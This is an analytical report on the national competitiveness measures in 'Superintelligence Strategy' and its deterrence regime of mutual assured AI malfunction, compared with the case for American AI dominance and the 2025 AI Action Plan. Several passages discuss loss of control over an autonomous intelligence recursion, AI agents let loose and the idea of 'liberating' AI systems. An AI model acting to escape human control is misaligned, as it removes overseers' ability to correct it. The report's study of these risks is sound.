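# The national competitiveness measures proposed alongside mutual assured AI malfunction

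## What the strategy proposes and the terms it uses

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on how states, especially the United States, should prepare for AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They released the paper in early March 2025, in a short version and a longer "expert version", which they revised in April.

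The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, rival great powers each threaten to sabotage any attempt by another to build superintelligence and dominate the rest. Nonproliferation aims to keep terrorists and other groups from turning AI into a weapon. Competitiveness, the subject of this report, covers domestic measures to strengthen a country, including chip factories, military AI and laws.

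In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a government project to develop AI with superhuman intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was using the same comparison around the time the strategy paper came out. In that paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected that such a project assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", omnicide being the death of everyone. They expected rivals to act first. They also rejected a moratorium on AI development, which they doubted states would keep.

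Hendrycks has since changed his position on that last point. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that in November 2026 Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He gave a domestic reason, saying that companies had for years blocked the narrow technical rules he used to favour. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state. A pause is compatible with deterrence, since states could threaten sabotage against anyone who broke it, but the 2025 paper no longer fully describes what Hendrycks wants governments to do.

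### How the deterrence part works

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the paper's argument but defines superintelligence slightly differently, as a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. Delaney's definition is probably more useful for deterrence, because a system that outclassed everyone at hacking, weapons design and military planning would alarm other governments even if it were poor at other tasks, such as writing novels.

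"Superintelligence Strategy" treats an intelligence recursion as the most worrying route to superintelligence. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors, which then design theirs. If, for example, the process ran ten times as fast as human research, a state that started it one year before its rivals would end that year about nine years of progress ahead of them. The paper warns that such a lead could give a state a strategic monopoly, meaning it could dominate all others, even those with nuclear weapons.

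All this needs compute, the processing power of AI chips. Developers use compute to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of internal numbers, or weights, that determine how it behaves. They then use more compute for inference, which means running the finished model each time someone gives it a task. Mostly the same chips can do both, and an intelligence recursion would need both because the AI systems doing the research have to run while their successors train.

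Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is the strategy's name for its deterrence regime. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state, including itself, if it loses control. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so they have a motive to stop the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, puts the premise more bluntly: no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

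Rival states would therefore watch one another's projects. If a project looked like a bid for superintelligence, rivals could start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centres with physical weapons. A government that expects this response has less reason to make such a bid, and because every great power can respond this way to every other, the restraint is mutual.

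The stability of mutual assured AI malfunction would depend a good deal on whether states have milder options than a military strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if leading AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the deterring state could threaten only ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Better data centre security, which the strategy calls for for other reasons, could therefore push a rival towards cruder weapons.

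Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM partly as a description. They think AI superpowers are already in this situation because large AI projects are relatively easy to wreck. They ask governments to make the situation safer, and the Center for AI Safety names three steps: clear protocols for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider war.

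The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by attaching a penalty to it. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, divides deterrence into three parts: a red line communicated to the other side, a credible threat to respond if they cross it, and a response that imposes a real penalty. Under mutual assured destruction, the red line is a nuclear attack and the penalty is devastation in return. Each power can retaliate even after the other has struck, so neither gains by striking first.

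MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in at least two ways. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence may start with a training run that looks from outside like any other. The penalty also differs. A nuclear power threatens the attacker's cities, a loss far greater than anything the attack could win, while a state that relies on MAIM threatens mainly the AI project itself. A government that expects sabotage to delay its project by only a few months may still decide that the bid is worth making.

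The nonproliferation part of the strategy deals with groups that such threats do not reach, like terrorists, who have no giant data centre to lose. It calls for governments to track high-end AI chips, stop smuggling, and guard the weights of powerful models as they guard classified intelligence. It also calls for developers to build in safeguards against misuse. The Center for AI Safety compares these safeguards to the checks DNA-synthesis firms use to refuse orders that could help someone make a biological weapon.

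### What the competitiveness chapter contains

The chapter on competitiveness is more of a mixture. Its recommendations fall under five heads:

- military AI, including drones, systems that assist commanders, and the means to attack an enemy's computers;
- factories at home for advanced AI chips, as cover against shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, where most of those chips come from;
- easier immigration for AI scientists;
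- law for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a person or organisation, their principal;
- political stability, which takes in AI forecasting and ways of sharing the gains from automation.

Summaries of the strategy differ in which of these measures they include. The newsletter covers weapons, chips, law and political stability, but leaves out immigration. The *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, from the Center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, mentions only chip manufacturing and agent law, and gives their purpose as ensuring that the United States "remains a leader in this critical technology". The authors' opinion article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, closes by pairing MAIM and nonproliferation with "renewed investment in American industry". Chips appear in all three, and they bear most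 directly on who could build superintelligence, because an attempt would run on them.

Immigration and political stability get little space in the debate that followed the paper, and a short account of them will do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the United States make it easier for foreign AI scientists to come and to stay. The main advantages are speed and cost. A chip factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build, while a government can change its visa rules comparatively fast, and the scientists arrive already trained. The measure is more threatening to a rival than it may appear, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to California reduces Chinese ability as well as adding to American ability, whereas a new factory in Arizona only adds to American ability. A visa holder could also work on anything from hospital software to starting an intelligence recursion,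 and foreign intelligence services would find it hard to tell which.

Political stability covers two different proposals. One is for governments to use AI forecasting, in which AI systems estimate how likely particular events are, much as professional forecasters do. Officials could then estimate a policy's probable consequences before adopting it. Better forecasts would be especially valuable under MAIM, where a government that misreads a rival's project may sabotage something harmless or overlook something dangerous. However, leaders in a crisis may not trust a machine's estimate, particularly an unwelcome one.

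The other proposal is for governments to spread the gains from automation more widely. If AI takes over work that now earns people a wage, income will shift towards whoever owns the chips and the models. *Superintelligence Strategy* justifies the proposal as much on grounds of national security as of fairness, because economic disruption can lead to political instability, which weakens a country. Of everything in the chapter, this gives a foreign rival the least cause for alarm. It assumes that AI will produce large gains to share, so it best suits a country that is adopting the technology fast.

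### Restraint in one contest, effort in another

The strategy asks states to give up bids for superintelligence and to enforce that restraint on each other with threats of sabotage. It also asks each state to compete harder in other ways, by acquiring more chips, AI weapons and AI scientists. The rest of this report examines whether these two pieces of advice are compatible.

Scholars of international relations call this worry a security dilemma, which arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Suppose a country builds missile defences because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour notices that its own missiles no longer deter an attack, so it builds more. Both countries have spent heavily without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a war. Drones and chip factories could have the same effect, whatever the government paying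 for them intends.

Some of the strategy's supporters have used language that invites this reading. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the Trump administration that America had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology", according to *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. This is consistent with the paper if the technology means AI in general, with only superintelligence ruled out. But the sentence doesn't make that distinction, and an official in Beijing would have little reason to assume it. In TIME, the strategy's authors argued for more chip design and manufacturing in America because Chinese competition could disrupt the West's decisive advantage in chips. That is an argument for keeping a lead in the main input to a bid for superintelligence.

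However, deterrence and racing do have opposite effects on the pace of AI development. A footnote in *Against racing to AGI* excludes MAIM from the kinds of racing that the paper criticises. Racers also try to slow their opponents, but mutual deterrence slows each side's own AI development too. This distinction holds for the threats of sabotage, but it does not obviously extend to measures meant solely to strengthen a country's AI industry and armed forces.

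There are broadly four positions on these measures. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states can compete hard in wealth and arms provided that they deter one another from bids for superintelligence. Advocates of American dominance want the United States to win the AI contest outright. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports their position, and RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes the plan's measures as steps to preserve American advantages in AI. Critics of national buildups reply that chip factories and AI weapons intensify the race, because rivals have to judge them by what they could do. Some people defend many of the same measures as resilience, because they think a country that can absorb a blockade, a cyberattack or a wave of job losses is safer whether or not deterrence holds.

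## The authors' case: compete in wealth and arms, deter bids for superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to keep competing even if asked to stop. No authority stands above states, so each one protects its own strength and compares it with that of others. They attribute this to caution more than ambition, since even a peaceful government cannot count on outside help if a stronger rival turns on it. They doubt a voluntary moratorium would work for the same reason. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

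In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks took a similar view of AI companies. He expected them to go as fast as they could, and he did not think their leaders' personalities mattered much, because competitive pressure leaves those leaders little choice.

If rivalry is a given, the main concern is how much the loser stands to lose. Some AI-enabled weapons would bring what the authors call subnuclear dominance: the owner could subdue its opponents in most conflicts, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. A strategic monopoly would overcome those nuclear weapons too. A state might gain one with sensors that reveal every submarine, or with a missile shield that could stop any retaliation. A country might not survive a rival's superintelligence, but it can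 survive falling behind in shipbuilding. Hendrycks and Khoja describe many ordinary military gaps as "costly but bearable".

A bid for superintelligence also endangers the country that makes it, and racing increases the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative were losing to a rival. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

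*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threats of sabotage to deter states from bidding for superintelligence, and it gives the risk of theft as another reason not to try. It argues that American companies could keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence only after years of effort, and only by driving out their Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most of them. It therefore advises superpowers to stop trying to be the only one with capable AI and to compete over chip production and drones instead, which it says "channels great-power rivalry into increasing power and resilience". In the podcast, Hendrycks added robotics and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union went on competing long after either could hope for a nuclear monopoly.

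A government can fund chips and drones while also pursuing superintelligence, and a chip factory helps with both, although the word "channels" suggests that effort put into the first comes out of the second. Only the threat of sabotage restrains states. If that threat fails, some of the competitiveness measures would help a state that made a bid for superintelligence. In the authors' own example, superintelligence might design a complete missile defence, but how fast a country could build it may depend on the industry it already had.

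The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect AI to make countries richer, and they think leaders with more to gain from trade would be more willing to ease tensions with rivals. Several states could then develop superintelligence together, without any one of them seizing it, by jointly supervising a slow intelligence recursion, accepting very little risk, and agreeing in advance how to share the benefits.

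This is the least developed part of the case. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a few sentences and do not explain who would supervise whom, or how China and the United States would divide the proceeds. It also fits poorly with the earlier measures. The authors hope that economic interdependence will bring rivals together, yet they want Western countries to stop relying on Chinese drone parts, which would remove some of that interdependence.

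Recent diplomacy gives some support to the idea of a joint approach. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said, the day after he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Four days before Trump spoke, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If the talks produce results, fear may have done more than the prospect of prosperity to bring them about.

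### Where the competitiveness measures fit

Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the Multipolar Strategy because it assumes that several powers will have advanced AI. They compare it with the moratorium, the Manhattan-style project for a monopoly, and a hands-off approach. Supporters of the hands-off approach oppose compulsory testing, would sell AI chips even to adversaries, and want American companies to keep publishing their model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues present the comparison as a table of low, medium and high control, and recommend the medium option in every row.

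| Issue | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Accelerate without restrictions | Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness | Pause AI |
| States holding AI that could serve as a weapon | All, including rogue states | Several responsible states | One state with a strategic monopoly |
| Government control of AI at home | None | Light laws, such as compulsory testing | Nationalisation |
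| Information security | Ordinary corporate security | Enough to stop rich terrorist groups | Enough to stop the most capable states |
| AI autonomy | Liberate AI systems | No rights for the foreseeable future | No rights ever |
| Limits on AI behaviour | Existing law only | The spirit of the law, including reasonable care and loyalty to the user | Refusal of anything that might harm or offend |
| Precedent | Biological Weapons Convention | International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates | Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy |

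Some of the rows depend on one another. A country that protects its models only against terrorists has to accept that another superpower may steal them, so medium security leads fairly directly to a world in which several states hold powerful AI. The table is less informative about competitiveness, because it covers how tightly governments restrict AI rather than how much they build. A government could follow every recommendation in the middle column and still buy as many chips as the most committed accelerationist would like, since the table sets no limit on the quantity.

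A second table matches threats to responses.

| Threat | Response |
|---|---|
| Shifting basis of power | Competitiveness, through domestic chip manufacturing |
| Destabilising superweapons | Deterrence |
| Terrorism | Nonproliferation |
| AI agents that someone has let loose | Nonproliferation |
| Gradual erosion of human control | Competitiveness, through AI forecasts and legal duties of loyalty |
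| Loss of control over an intelligence recursion | Deterrence |

The "shifting basis of power" refers to the growing importance of AI chips to national power. In the past, a country's influence rested largely on its wealth and the size of its population. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn money into labour by buying chips, and a small country with many chips could outproduce a large one with few. Hendrycks and colleagues write that possession of advanced chips "may define a nation's power". A country that relied on Taiwan for chips would also rely on it for much of its future workforce, so they propose building chip factories at home.

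In the table, forecasting and agent law are meant to keep people in charge as companies and governments hand more decisions to machines. They look more defensive here than they did under the heading of competitiveness, and neither poses much threat to a rival.

The table omits drones, although the authors offer them as the main outlet for military rivalry. The paper also lists "next-generation drones" among the possible subnuclear superweapons, so it treats the same technology as both a safe thing to compete over and an example of a sweeping military advantage. The authors could reply that today's cheap battlefield drones are far from being superweapons, but a country that competes hard over drones will be trying to bring them closer to that.

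### How Hendrycks and Khoja defended the scheme

By September 2025, critics had raised enough objections to MAIM that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wrote a long essay in reply. When Khoja shared the essay, he wrote that its case for deterrence was perhaps better than the original paper's.

One group of critics, led by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman, argued that threats might not stop a determined state. It would lose its project whether it halted or was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can still be useful if states direct their threats at the riskiest ways of developing AI. A government determined to build superintelligence could start an automated intelligence recursion, or it could keep its own scientists in charge and go more slowly. If rivals threaten to sabotage the recursion in particular,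 the slower route becomes relatively more attractive.

Deterring only fully automated AI research also suits the competitiveness measures best, because it leaves the rest of the industry alone, as long as rivals can tell such research from other AI work. If the threat covered all advanced AI, every large data centre would be a potential target, including those that serve hospitals and banks, and few companies would want to invest.

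Hendrycks and Khoja's other important argument is that hardening a project against sabotage makes a state less competitive, because it takes money and time away from research. The 2025 paper estimated that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. If a state went ahead anyway and also refused inspections, other governments could reasonably conclude that it was making a bid for dominance.

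Competition and deterrence support each other when the economic race is close, because a government in that position can't easily afford to bury its data centres, so they stay exposed. The effect is weaker for a country that is well ahead. If America had far more chips and money than China, it could use much of that advantage to protect its data centres and still be in front.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to lead to inspections eventually, because states under threat would rather open their data centres than have rivals attack them on a guess. In their essay, they say very little about the rest of the strategy and do not defend chip factories, drone production or agent law. One of their arguments makes the factories harder to justify. They argue that sabotage is feasible partly because a powerful state could block the fragile supply chain for AI hardware for months or years. Domestic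 chip manufacturing is meant to make that supply chain less fragile, which would deprive Chinese saboteurs of one of their easier targets, although they could still attack an American factory or the data centres it supplied.

### Three claims about chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that advanced chips may define national power, that the West should keep its "decisive AI chip advantage", and that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". These claims are hard to reconcile. If chips bring power and America keeps a decisive lead in them, China would seem to face the kind of disadvantage it will not accept.

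"Superintelligence Strategy" warns that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's chip advantage, give China a decisive lead in AI capabilities, and so allow it to "potentially become a unipolar force". In the podcast Hendrycks called this a "clear loss condition" for the United States. But a Chinese official could reason the same way about America's present lead in chips, which must threaten China's security if a Chinese lead would threaten America's. The paper also cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its score on standard tests, which makes it difficult to argue that chips matter for wealth but hardly at all for capability.

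The three claims can all be true only if extra chips let a country run more AI workers without making those workers much better. If America and China had equally good models but America had five times as many chips, America could run five times as many AI engineers and accountants. Its economy would probably grow faster, but no American system could do anything that a Chinese one couldn't. The state of the competition in March 2025 gave this some support. Frazier and colleagues record Hendrycks's view that the two countries had similar models and data, and that America's main advantage was in chips.

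This separation between number and quality does not hold in AI research. In an intelligence recursion, a country with five times the chips could run five times as many AI researchers and might soon have better models too. The condition therefore holds only while deterrence prevents a recursion, and deterrence must be strongest against the country with the most chips.

China would also have to tolerate the gap. It might do so if it expected to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues say that China invests about as much in its chip industry each year as America committed through the whole CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip making. But the American measures are meant to keep America ahead, so the more they succeed, the less reason China has to be patient.

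Finally, China would need to remain able to wreck an American project. This is perhaps the easiest condition to meet, because a country doesn't need the most chips to bribe an insider or fire a missile. Hendrycks said in the podcast that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, would let spies read most of what goes on at the leading American laboratories. The authors also want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. America would then be protecting its chip supply from a war over Taiwan while agreeing to leave the finished data centres open to attack, a policy that a government could adopt but would have trouble explaining to voters.

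In a consistent version of the strategy, America leads in the number of chips, both sides have models of similar quality, and each can still destroy the other's most dangerous projects. The authors never describe it this way, and some of their language conflicts with it. In TIME they describe MAIM as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage", which is an odd aim for a system of mutual restraint. An appendix to the paper proposes measures of progress, and the heading for competitiveness is "relative power over other states". One measure is the percentage of high-end AI chips that a country makes at home. The heading suggests that this means a share of world production, where one country's gain is another's loss, rather than a share of the chips the country uses, which every country could raise at once.

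Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, avoid the problem by giving up the advantage. Their recommended scenario also relies on a threat of destruction, "mutually assured compute destruction", and delays superintelligence until 2040. But it makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which removes most of a rival's reason to feel threatened. It would be far harder to win support in Washington for this than for a plan that keeps America ahead.

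### Where the authors have moved since

Hendrycks has moved furthest, calling in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. That proposal belongs in the high-control column of his own table, under "Pause AI". But it may fit the channelling argument better than the original plan did. If training runs were capped in size, a country with more chips could run more copies of existing models but could not train a much larger one. Countries could then compete over chips with less risk that a lead in chips would become a lead in capability. This would depend heavily on whether the pause also covered automated research on smaller models.

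Hendrycks has also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about what drives AI companies. In 2025 he thought their behaviour was largely preset and told people to pressure governments instead. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at these companies, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Threats between states were not designed to address that risk. A government may hold back because it fears sabotage, but an employee who would welcome humanity's replacement does not see the same outcomes as losses.

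Wang now runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because of AI. The 2025 paper called corporate efforts to build superintelligence "AI Manhattan Projects", and Wang has since taken charge of one. He has nonetheless become more openly worried. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Wang wrote in November that people would struggle to control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

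That much agrees with the paper. But Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also quotes Wang as saying it is "equally hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. This casts doubt on the strategy's final stage, in which states jointly and carefully develop a superintelligence. Careful supervision may make the process safer without making the result controllable. When critics pressed him, Wang replied that the path was not inevitable and cited Mark Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to customers, not to self-improving AI. This applies the channelling argument within a company, where no rival's threat enforces it.

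Schmidt's recent comments are mostly about China. The technology site IT之家, in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), reported a talk in which he said that limits on chip sales to China, which he had worked hard to introduce, were beginning to fail, and that Chinese developers had built top models on weaker hardware. He said he liked America having a real competitor but disliked China's enthusiasm for open models, which nobody controls. In October 2026, according to *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a brief report in the state newspaper China Daily (中国日报), he put the American lead at about six months, down from one or two years. He also said that the contest was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy. A Chinese state newspaper has obvious reasons to feature those remarks, but they fit the idea of competition that both sides can survive.

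If Schmidt is right about the hardware, America's lead in chips has not given it a large lead in capability, and China has less cause for alarm than the 2025 paper implies. Chips would also matter less than the paper claims, which would weaken the argument for spending so much on factories. A six-month gap is small only if research continues at its present speed. With the tenfold acceleration the paper uses as an example, a country that began an intelligence recursion six months before its rival would be about five years ahead by the time the rival began its own.

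## The case for American dominance, and how the 2025 AI Action Plan compares

Advocates of American dominance reason roughly that if a six-month lead in AI could grow into one of several years, the safest course is to make sure the United States holds it. They agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence could overturn the military balance, but they conclude that the United States has to reach it first. Building chip factories, power stations and military AI is then their whole strategy, and they see no need for a standoff over sabotage.

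Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for American dominance in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The country in the lead might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could launch.

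A country that far ahead would hardly need to threaten anyone's data centres, because no sensible rival would start a fight it was certain to lose. The Gulf War is poor evidence for this claim. The coalition's technology won the war, but the prospect of facing it did not stop Saddam Hussein from invading Kuwait or persuade him to leave. He may not have understood how far behind he was. A rival could easily make the same mistake about AI, because an AI lead is harder to see from outside than a lead in tanks.

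Aschenbrenner also thinks arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a close race because it would reward whoever cheats. Under a treaty, each government would know that the other could resume work, start an intelligence explosion (much the same thing as an intelligence recursion) and pull away within months. He wrote before the MAIM proposal appeared, and its supporters can answer that rivals would sabotage the cheat. But if the sabotage failed, the country that had held back would be behind.

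China could also use the time. By Aschenbrenner's account, it could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's AI chip offered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest training runs more than chips would, and he expected Chinese spies to steal any algorithms China lacked. On his account, power supply and laboratory security would deserve at least as much government attention as chip factories.

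The best argument for American dominance is about safety, because it gives people who fear losing control of AI a reason to want an American lead. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, to check that they can still trust their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be ahead, but one with only a two-month lead would probably keep going for fear of losing it.

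This argument depends on the US having a large lead and a government willing to give some of it up. In October 2026, Schmidt put the American lead at about six months, so a six-month delay would erase it. Some advocates of dominance give a smaller figure for part of the gap. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, take three months on average to catch up with the best systems. Mahmood wrote this for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The government may also be unwilling to accept a delay. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of Trump's AI task force, told Axios that one of the task force's instructions is that nothing should hold up innovation (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

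Aschenbrenner also cares who wins. A dictator with superintelligence could command police and soldiers that never disobey, and might never lose power. He favours an American victory less because he thinks American values are superior than because he is unsure which values are right, and so prefers societies that can correct their mistakes. MAIM doesn't address this worry, because it would leave the Chinese Communist Party with powerful AI. An advocate of dominance may well see that as MAIM's main defect.

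The case for dominance is weakest for the period before America has won. If a lead of a few months would let the United States disarm China, Chinese leaders have a strong reason to attack the American project while their missiles still work. Aschenbrenner could reply that they would be risking nuclear war over a forecast. He also wants America to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but that precedent fits badly. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost two decades when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Soviet diplomats helped draft the treaty. It came out of a standoff between two armed powers, which is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

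### Dominance as government policy

In Washington, "dominance" has a looser meaning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, ends by calling the plan "our roadmap to victory". In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

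The 2025 AI Action Plan never mentions superintelligence. It predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits, so it calls for allies to use American chips, models and applications. This is closer to market dominance than to the sudden military supremacy that Aschenbrenner describes. A government could in principle win a race for market dominance while agreeing with China that neither would start an intelligence recursion, but it could not win Aschenbrenner's race under that agreement because the prize is superintelligence itself. The plan does not make this distinction, and its recommendations for the armed forces aim at "global military preeminence".

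The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, also promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Four months later, Kupor told Axios that officials might disagree about regulation but agreed that "we need to win".

### From the strategy to the plan

Before drafting the plan, the administration invited proposals from the public, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent in recommendations based on "Superintelligence Strategy" and organized under the same three headings. Under competitiveness, the published summary lists faster domestic chip production, easier immigration for leading AI researchers, and secure supply chains for drones and robots. It leaves out laws for AI agents, possibly because the Fund judged that officials looking for rules to abolish would not welcome new ones.

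The summary departs further from the paper on deterrence. In the paper, the threat of sabotage restrains America too. The Fund asks the United States and its allies to deter "strategic competitors from pursuing destabilizing AI projects" through better intelligence and offensive cyber capabilities. It also wants developers to report more to the American government, but it does not ask America to hold back. The summary had therefore dropped the mutual restraint in mutual assured AI malfunction before the White House wrote its plan.

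| Issue | Superintelligence Strategy | Action Fund's summary | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Prevent a strategic monopoly, and compete by other means | American leadership and global stability | Global dominance |
| Chip factories | Build at home, mainly as cover against an invasion of Taiwan | Speed up domestic production | Continue subsidised projects with fewer conditions |
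| Drones | End reliance on Chinese parts | Guarantee supply chains | Call meetings to identify supply problems |
| Military adoption | Drones, systems to assist commanders, cyberattack | Offensive cyber capabilities | Automate military work, test autonomous systems, reserve computing power for emergencies |
| Scientists from abroad | Easier immigration | Easier immigration | No proposal |
| AI agents | Legal duties such as reasonable care and loyalty | No proposal | No proposal |
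| Chip exports and location | Track advanced chips and stop smuggling | Compulsory location checks, with licences and notification | "Explore" location checks, and add controls on parts for chipmaking machines |
| Foreign AI projects | Threaten sabotage, and live under the same threat | Gather intelligence and build the means to deter | Gather intelligence |

The Action Plan includes neither mutual restraint nor threats against rival AI projects. Its closest equivalent to the deterrence part of the strategy is a recommendation to collect and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". That recommendation appears in a passage about helping American organisations adopt AI, and the plan includes no guidance on how officials should respond to alarming intelligence.

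Export controls hurt rival projects, and the plan would tighten them. It proposes to restrict the component systems of chipmaking machines, which earlier controls largely missed, and to use tariffs against allies that supply what the United States withholds. But deterrence requires that a rival be able to avoid the penalty by changing its behavior. The plan would deny China advanced chips regardless of what Chinese laboratories did with them, so the controls may slow an intelligence recursion without giving anyone a reason to renounce one.

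Both documents recommend similar chip factories, but for different reasons. The plan cites jobs, technological leadership and supply chains that foreign rivals cannot disrupt, and it never mentions Taiwan. It asks the office that runs the CHIPS Act subsidies to seek a strong return for the taxpayer and to drop conditions unrelated to chips. The different motives could affect how quickly the factories are built. A country that wants jobs and value for money can build more slowly than one insuring itself against an invasion of Taiwan, which needs enough capacity before the invasion comes, even at a poor return.

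The plan devotes far more space to electricity than to chip factories. Under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", it proposes to exempt many data centres from full environmental review, open federal land to them and expand the grid. Energy is not one of the five headings in the strategy's competitiveness chapter. The plan's emphasis on energy matches Aschenbrenner's diagnosis, whether or not he influenced it. The plan also proposes to train American electricians and cooling technicians, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would bring in scientists from abroad.

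One military recommendation is for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority on their computers in a national emergency. This matters more for deterrence than its position in a long list suggests, because a Chinese analyst estimating how much computing power the American government could put behind a sudden project would then have a reason to count commercial data centres as well.

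The plan leans against the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that the law hold AI agents to standards such as reasonable care. It tells officials to review investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, and ensure that they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". An official could accept both positions by arguing that reasonable care is not an undue burden, but a company facing that duty would probably disagree.

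Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard model weights, but the plan encourages American companies to publish them, because the White House expects open models to become global standards in some areas and wants those standards to be American. The plan still leaves the decision to each developer. If Mahmood's three-month figure is right, publication gives defenders very little time to prepare for whatever the models can do.

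### What the government had carried out by December 2026

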